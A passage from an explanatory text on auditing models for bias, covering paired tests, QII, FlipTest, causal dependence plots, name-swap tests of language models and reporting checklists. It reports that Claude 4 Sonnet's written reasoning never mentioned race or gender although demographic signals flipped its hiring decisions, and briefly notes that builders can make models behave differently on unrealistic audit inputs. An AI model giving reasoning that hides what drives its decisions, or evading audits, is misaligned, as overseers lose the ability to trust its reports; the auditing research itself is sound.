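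Ferrara takes a result better than chance as proof that the model treats the groups differently, which may be too strong. In the example with two characteristics, a man and a woman with the same characteristics receive the same score and the same explanation. Whether the model treats the groups unequally depends partly on whether its use of those characteristics is justified.

### When the changed person could not exist

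Another objection to the paired test is that an altered record may describe a person who could not exist. Changing only the sex in a married man's record, for example, can produce a woman listed as a husband. Even if the person could exist, she may be unusual, such as a woman whose job, hours and career breaks are all typical of men.

Such copies can still reveal that a model uses the protected attribute directly, but they cannot show how the model would have treated a woman if she had been a man all her life, because many of her other entries might then have been different.

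### Quantitative input influence

Datta and colleagues deliberately break the correlation between features. Their example is a moving company whose hiring model takes gender and weight-lifting ability as inputs. Because the two are correlated with each other and with the hiring decision, an auditor cannot tell from the company's past decisions which one the model uses. The difference matters legally because the company might be able to defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity.

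Their measure, *quantitative input influence* or QII, replaces one input with a random draw from the whole population and keeps the others. If Q is the quantity of interest, the influence of input *i* is

ι(i) = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with *i* replaced).

In the example, the company hires 20% of women. Replacing their gender at random does not change that rate, but replacing their lifting ability at random raises it. The auditor concludes that the model relies on lifting ability and not on gender. This marginal method chooses replacement values without considering a person's other attributes, so the altered records can be unrealistic.

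The auditor can choose what Q measures. When Q was the share of individual decisions that change, the influence of gender in the logistic regression on census data was 0.036 with gender as an input and 0 without it. The 0.036 is smaller than the share of decisions that would flip in a paired test, because a random draw often returns the original gender. With equal numbers of men and women, the influence would be half that share.

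Q can also be the gap between groups, which makes the method useful for finding proxies. In the example where men average 0.40 and women 0.10, replacing sex leaves the gap at 0.30. Replacing the proxy gives both groups an average of 0.25, which closes the gap. The proxy therefore has an influence of 0.30 and sex has none. This result is more informative than the conditional credit for sex because it identifies the feature responsible for the gap.

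In an income model trained on the census data, marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women. But a feature correlated with a protected attribute can narrow the gap between groups. In a model that predicted arrests from survey data, using drug history reduced the difference between racial groups, even though drug history was correlated with race. Removing every correlated feature could therefore make a model less fair by this measure.

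Datta and colleagues leave the final judgement to people. They note that most people accept standardised test scores in university admissions, although the scores may be a proxy for several protected attributes. They add that some universities have stopped using the scores for this reason.

A proxy may also be a combination of inputs. Suppose a model checks whether exactly one of two yes-or-no answers is "yes". Men and women could be equally likely to answer "yes" to each question, so that neither answer alone indicates sex, even though 80% of men and 20% of women give exactly one "yes". *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) covers this case by defining proxy use in terms of how strongly an intermediate result inside the program is associated with the protected attribute and how much it influences the output. To measure influence, the auditor replaces the intermediate result with its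 value for another randomly chosen person and finds how often the output changes. This requires access to the program's internal steps, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Matched counterparts

Instead of altering a woman's record, an auditor can compare her with a similar man. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, choose the matches for a whole group at once:

1. Define a distance between two people, based on the differences between their features.
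2. Pair each woman with a man so that the total distance over all pairs is as small as possible.
3. Run the model on both members of each pair.
4. List the women who receive a worse decision than their counterparts, and separately those who receive a better one. These lists are the *flipsets*.
5. Find which features differ most, and most consistently, between the people in a flipset and their counterparts.

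Step 2 is an *optimal transport* problem. Because the counterparts together have the same distribution as real men, the model is unlikely to have to extrapolate. Solving the problem exactly gave matches that depended heavily on who was in the sample, so Black and colleagues trained a neural network to generate approximate counterparts.

This method detects the proxy in the earlier example. Of every 100 women, 20 have the characteristic, compared with 80 of every 100 men. Matching the women to the men as closely as possible pairs the 20 women who have it with men who also have it, and 20 of the women who lack it with men who also lack it. The other 60 women lack it but are paired with men who have it. Those men score 0.5 higher, which makes the average gap across all 100 pairs 0.30.

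Black and colleagues tested the method on arrest data that the city of Chicago had collected to identify people likely to be involved in a violent crime. They deliberately built a biased classifier that used only age and the number of drug arrests, and the number of drug arrests was correlated with race. The classifier labelled 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had white counterparts labelled low risk. Of the 37,877 Black people labelled low risk, only 4 had white counterparts labelled high risk. The number of drug arrests was the feature that differed most between the 1,290 people and their counterparts, as the researchers had intended.

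Errors in the matching do not explain such a lopsided result. Matching two groups with the same distribution produced small flipsets of similar size, 167 people in one and 148 in the other. But the bias in the Chicago test was strong and deliberately added, so the test does not show how well the method would detect a subtler bias.

Flipsets can also reveal unfairness within a group. If matching is exact and the groups are the same size, the two flipsets are equally large whenever both groups receive favourable decisions at the same rate. Black and colleagues used artificial hiring data to examine a model that another team had trained to equalise the hiring rates of men and women. The women it favoured over their counterparts tended to have much longer hair than the women it disfavoured, which a comparison of hiring rates would have missed.

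A person and their counterpart can differ in more than the protected attribute, so a flip may come from a feature that the model is justified in using, such as work experience. The result also depends on how the auditor measures distance. When the groups differ greatly, the method has to pair people who are not very similar. In another test on the Chicago data, it matched some older Black people with younger white people, and the difference in age caused the model's decisions to flip. Black and colleagues therefore treat a flipset as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

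These audits also assume that the model's builders are not trying to evade them. People can make a model behave differently on unrealistic inputs, so an audit should not rely on those inputs alone.

### Changing what follows from the attribute

An auditor can also use a causal model to decide which entries should change. In *Causal Dependence Plots*, Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) start with a diagram and equations that describe how the features affect one another. For each record, they estimate the part of each feature that the equations do not explain. They then change one feature, recalculate the features that depend on it while keeping the unexplained parts fixed, and run the machine-learning model on the result.

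A plot of these predictions shows *total dependence*, while a plot made with the other features held at their original values shows *direct dependence*. Loftus and colleagues prove that ceteris paribus curves and partial dependence plots show only direct dependence.

The two can have opposite signs. In one of their examples, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S. Leaving out random noise, the equations are

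F = 2P³ and S = F − P².

Suppose a model has learned the salary equation exactly, and P rises from 0.5 to 1. If funding stays at 0.25, the predicted salary falls from 0 to −0.75. If funding rises to 2, as the first equation requires, the prediction rises from 0 to 1.

In the proxy example, the direct dependence on sex is zero. If being a man makes someone more likely to have the characteristic, the total dependence is 0.30. But the association could instead come from how the lender found its customers. Perhaps the characteristic is union membership, and the lender found most of its male customers through a union and most of its female customers through a shop. In that case, changing a customer's sex would not change their membership, and the total dependence would be zero. The lender's records could look the same in both cases.

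The average can also hide uncertainty about individuals. If no woman would lose the characteristic by being a man, 60 women in every 100 would gain it, and their scores would rise. If a woman's present status were unrelated to the status she would have as a man, 64 would gain the characteristic and 4 would lose it. The average change in score is 0.30 in both cases, but 60% of scores change in the first and 68% in the second.

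Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the results of several plausible causal models together. They propose using their method to audit for fairness, but their experiments used simulations and data on breast cancer. The method's main advantage for an auditor is that it makes the causal assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them.

### Changing a name in a prompt

Social scientists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them job applications that differ only in details such as the applicant's name. Researchers now test language models in the same way, by changing such details in the prompt, the written instructions given to the model. An early study, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023), tested Claude 2.0, a model that Anthropic has since replaced many times.

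"Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions" used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions such as loans, visas and job offers, where "yes" was always the better answer for the person concerned. Filling in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 prompts. Another version gave the person's age but replaced the stated race and gender with a name. The study then compared the log odds of "yes" with those for a 60-year-old white man.

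Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer "yes" for women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to for older people. The effects of race were much smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal greatly reduced the differences.

A prompt can be unrealistic because its details contradict one another. Tamkin and colleagues removed questions about children and students to avoid phrases such as "a 90-year-old child". Other unlikely combinations are harder to exclude. One of their prompts describes a junior accountant with a few years of experience, who is plausible at 30 but very unusual at 100. Such combinations may partly explain the model's lower scores for older people. A woman's name would also look out of place on the résumé of someone who attended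 Morehouse College, a men's college.

A changed prompt can describe a realistic person in unrealistic wording. Few recruiters would write "a white female accountant" in a request to a hiring tool, so a test that changes the name instead is closer to ordinary use. A simple check is to read the changed prompt without seeing the original and ask whether a real user might have sent it.

But changing a name can change the sex, ethnicity, age, religion and social class it suggests, and the model may respond to any of these. Names associated with the same group can also produce different results. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 62% and 54% of applicants under two names associated with Black people, and for 57% and 49% under two names associated with white people. The average difference is 5 percentage points in favour of the Black applicants. An auditor who tried only one name from each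 group could find a difference of 13 points in their favour or 3 points against them, depending on the names chosen. Using many names for each group, matched for the age and class they suggest, reduces these problems but does not remove them.

### How a realistic prompt changes the result

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether a model that passes a simple audit also passes one that looks more like real hiring. They changed the names on résumés from the information technology sector to signal race and gender, then asked several models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

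Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points when they gave four open models simple prompts. They then added an employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Across all the models and settings, the differences in interview rates reached 12 points. When gaps appeared, they consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

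The effect of the added details was hard to predict. With Meta's company description in the prompt, the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone in this last test, so the researchers used an older version instead. The bias remained after they removed phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

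These results show how much a paired test depends on the details it holds fixed. A partial dependence curve also depends on its starting records, but a prompt contains many more details that an auditor might leave out. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore use the employer's actual prompt and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes. Karvonen and Marks's experiments were still simpler than real hiring because they typically left out detailed job descriptions.

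Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network. They compared two historically Black institutions, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige, region or academic focus.

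To find out whether race was responsible, they changed the models' internal calculations. At each layer, a language model represents text as a list of numbers, **v**. Using a separate set of artificial prompts, they found the direction **u** in which these lists differed most clearly on average between Black and white people. They then replaced each **v** with

**v** − (**v** · **u** − b)**u**,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. They made the same change for gender. This greatly reduced the bias from college names, which suggests that the models had inferred race from them. It isn't proof, because the prompts used to find the direction may have carried other signals as well.

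Asking Claude 4 Sonnet for its reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which the model's decision flipped when they changed the demographic signal. Its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

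## Reporting the result so that others can judge it

Different methods have given five figures for years of employment in the lender's formula. Partial dependence falls by 0.10, and the gap in predicted risk between applicants with short and long employment is 0.2125. The 25-year-old's Shapley value is 0.050 or 0.066, depending on the method, and shuffling the feature raises the squared error by 0.0194. All five are correct, so readers can't tell what a number means if a report only calls it the "effect" of employment.

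### A sample report

The lender's engineer could report a test of years employed as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How does the program respond when only years employed changes? |
| Model and output | Default-risk model, version 1.0; predicted probability of default |
| Feature changed | Years employed |
| Feature held fixed | Age |
| Replacement values | 2, 8, 18 and 35 years, the values in the lender's table |
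| Background data | The four applicants, each tested with all four values (16 records) |
| Unrealistic records | 4 of 16, counting anyone who would have started work before age 16 |
| Result | Between 8 and 18 years, the prediction falls by 0.10 for every applicant. It does not change between 2 and 8 or between 18 and 35. |
| Uncertainty | Repeating the test gives the same figures. Another model that agrees with this one on all four real records shows an average fall of only 0.05. |
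| Claims not supported | How often people default, what would happen if someone worked for longer, and where between 8 and 18 years the fall occurs |

The report should identify the version of the model and of the software that prepares its inputs, since a change to either can change the result. It should also give the scale of the output, such as probability or log odds.

The report should list what the analyst held fixed, because many tables contain columns calculated from other columns. Suppose the lender also recorded the age at which each applicant started work. If the engineer changed years employed but left the starting age alone, the record would be inconsistent. The report should say whether the engineer recalculated it.

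The report should name the background data, which for curves means the starting records. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background data changes the quantity SHAP estimates. Two analysts using different background data can therefore disagree without either making an error.

The share of unrealistic records depends on how the analyst counts them, so the analyst should state the counting rule and whether the result depends on those records. In the sample report, the fall in the 25-year-old's prediction appears only in impossible records, but the three older applicants show the same fall in possible ones. Deleting the impossible records and averaging the rest would be a mistake, because the 25-year-old would count in the average at 8 years but not at 18. The average prediction would then fall by 0.127, from 0.194 to 0.067.

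*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* lists the sampling of feature subsets, the sampling of background records and the training of the model as sources of uncertainty. An analyst can measure the uncertainty from each by repeating the calculation with new random draws, new background records and refitted models, though refitting matters less to an engineer asking about one particular program. Few researchers seem to check any of this. *CLE-SH* (2024), which introduces a software package for the purpose, surveyed recent medical papers that used SHAP and found only one that applied statistics to the values, and it did not do so to validate them.

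### The 2026 checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes ten items that every study using feature attributions should report. The survey covers methods that divide one prediction among its features. It excludes partial dependence, so applying the list to every test that changes a single input takes some judgement.

| Item | Importance for a single-input test |
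|---|---|
| 1. Model, training and output | Essential |
| 2. What counts as a feature, and how the results are displayed | Essential |
| 3. Baseline or reference data | Essential for averages and Shapley values |
| 4. How the method fills in or changes features | Essential |
| 5. Path or sampling design | Essential; for a curve, this means the replacement values |
| 6. Mathematical properties the method satisfies | Useful for Shapley values |
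| 7. Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Essential whenever the method samples anything |
| 8. Sanity checks | Rarely needed for a curve |
| 9. A measure of faithfulness or stability | Rarely needed for a curve |
| 10. Known ways the method can fail | Essential |

Sarpong and Commey treat the first five items as primary for Shapley values, especially the fourth, which includes the choice between marginal and conditional methods. They argue that without it, a reported Shapley value is "an underdetermined quantity".

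The eighth item includes checking whether an explanation changes when random numbers replace the model's learned parameters. The ninth covers whether the scores match the model's behaviour (faithfulness) and are stable under small changes. A ceteris paribus curve consists of the model's predictions, so it needs neither check to show that it describes the model at the points tested. Both checks are more useful for Shapley values, although many measures of faithfulness also use unrealistic inputs.

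The list has some gaps for this purpose, since it does not require the analyst to say what decision the test is meant to inform or to count the unrealistic records. Sarpong and Commey's example of a completed checklist, for a credit-risk model, shows why a count would help. It reports a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio, but a reader cannot tell from this how many of the altered records were impossible. Sarpong and Commey also claim "no sampling error" because the algorithm is exact. The calculation is exact for the 1,000 reference records used, but another 1,000 would give slightly different values.

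Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. An analyst could use it for the technical details and add the question, the share of unrealistic records and the claims the result does not support, as in the sample report.

### Wording the result

The following sentence is true to the model:

> In version 1.0, changing years employed from 8 to 18 and leaving age alone lowers each applicant's predicted probability of default by 0.10.

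This one is true to the data:

> The two applicants with at least ten years of employment have an average predicted probability of default 0.2125 lower than the other two.

A careless summary might combine them:

> Applicants with at least ten years of employment are 0.10 less likely to default than other applicants.

The number in the faulty sentence comes from altered records in which age stayed the same, so it doesn't support a comparison of real groups whose ages differ. The sentence also makes a claim about defaults, but the test measured only predictions.

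This kind of mistake is common in published research. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, another attribution method. About 42.5% of them treated the explanations as evidence about relationships in the data. One interpreted SHAP values as showing which smartphone features customers prefer.

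In simulations where they knew the true relationships, Wang and colleagues found that the explanations were often reasonable on average but sometimes badly wrong, even when the model predicted accurately. Among the properties of the data, correlation between features was the main cause of these errors. Disagreement between the explanations of equally accurate models was a useful warning sign. Wang and colleagues recommend using such explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

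Sarpong and Commey list causal claims that also appear in applied papers. One, which they rightly reject, is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its attribution. A ninth year of employment, for example, would leave the prediction for the 35-year-old unchanged. But an engineer who changes one entry and sees the prediction fall can say that the change caused the fall, as long as the claim is about the model's input and not the applicant's life.

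### How analysts respond to Shapley values

Even a correctly worded explanation may not help the person who reads it. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and the University of Porto. They used 3,735 case reviews to compare eight formulations of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts.

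The cases came from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud, each with two predictive models. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The formulation varied at random, but the layout stayed the same. Some cases had no explanation.

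The results are odds ratios, where the odds are p/(1 − p), and a ratio above 1 means a higher probability. Accuracy and confidence are compared with cases that had no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation. The approximate 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the published standard errors.

| How the method fills in unknown features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
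|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| The feature's mean | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Even draws from a fixed range | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal: values taken together from one record | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
| Independent: each value drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
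| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Counterfactual: values from a case altered to change the prediction | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Records whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

No formulation reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a useful improvement. If participants were right 80% of the time without an explanation, the interval for the independent formulation would put their accuracy with one anywhere from 77% to 87%.

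Confidence rose clearly with the mean, conditional and counterfactual formulations. If people had made half of their decisions with strong confidence before, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. The interval for the last formulation in the table only just excludes 1, and the intervals for the other four include it. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence" is therefore too strong.

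The independent formulation had the highest clarity rating, but its lead over several other formulations is uncertain because its interval overlaps theirs. It treats the unknown features as unrelated to one another as well as to the known ones, so it can create even more unrealistic records than the ordinary marginal method.

The participants also saw approximate explanations, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values quickly. On average, the network for the independent formulation identified the correct top feature 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the conditional formulation and 53% for the counterfactual one. The conditional and counterfactual formulations, which had the largest increases in confidence, were therefore most often wrong about the top feature by their own definitions. The uneven accuracy also makes it harder to attribute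 differences in the ratings to the definitions alone.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. Adding an explanation increased confidence but not accuracy, which was 48.8%.

### What this means for debugging and auditing

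Participants in the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues judged individual cases, not the model, so the study did not test debugging or auditing. To test explanations for debugging, researchers could plant a fault, such as the swapped operating rooms in the hospital model, and count how many engineers find it. Clarity ratings don't measure whether people find faults, so they are a weak reason to choose the independent formulation for debugging or auditing. The increase in confidence is still a reason for caution, because an auditor who feels surer without being more accurate may stop looking too early.

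*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, 2026) is closer to an audit. The researchers built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, slightly below the 94.8% from predicting that everyone would pass. The 83 participants judged eight candidates using the model's predictions. One group saw only the candidate, the prediction and basic information about the model's origin. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates.

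Participants who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody worked out the rule completely. The extra details were accurate, but Correll and colleagues had chosen them to hide the bias, so the study cannot separate the effect of more information from that of misleading information.

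A paired test would have immediately shown that this model's predictions depend on race, because changing only a Black man's race turns a predicted fail into a pass. An audit report should put that result first, ahead of general accuracy figures and charts of unused features. The technical details in the checklist are still necessary, but they can go in an appendix.

Showing people a model's bias may help them make less biased decisions. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions. Participants were less biased by sex and ethnicity when they saw AI recommendations with a display of the AI's ethnic bias than when they decided alone, but the improvement over recommendations without the display was marginal. The bias figures came from a random number generator, so the study does not show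 that such displays help people find bias in a real model.

Asking readers whether they understand a report is not enough either. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict a simulated AI's decisions from highlighted sections of a curve. With fully correct highlights, people averaged 69% correct, compared with 50% by chance, though many did no better than chance. When only 55% of the highlighted area was correct, the average fell to 52.5%. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlights were fully correct.

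An analyst can test a draft report in the same way by giving it to a colleague with two questions. For the sample report, the first could be what the model would predict for the 35-year-old if the entry for years employed were 18. The colleague can work out the answer, 0.125, from the current prediction of 0.225. The second could be whether ten more years of work would make this applicant less likely to default. A colleague who has understood the report will say that changing an input to the model cannot show this.
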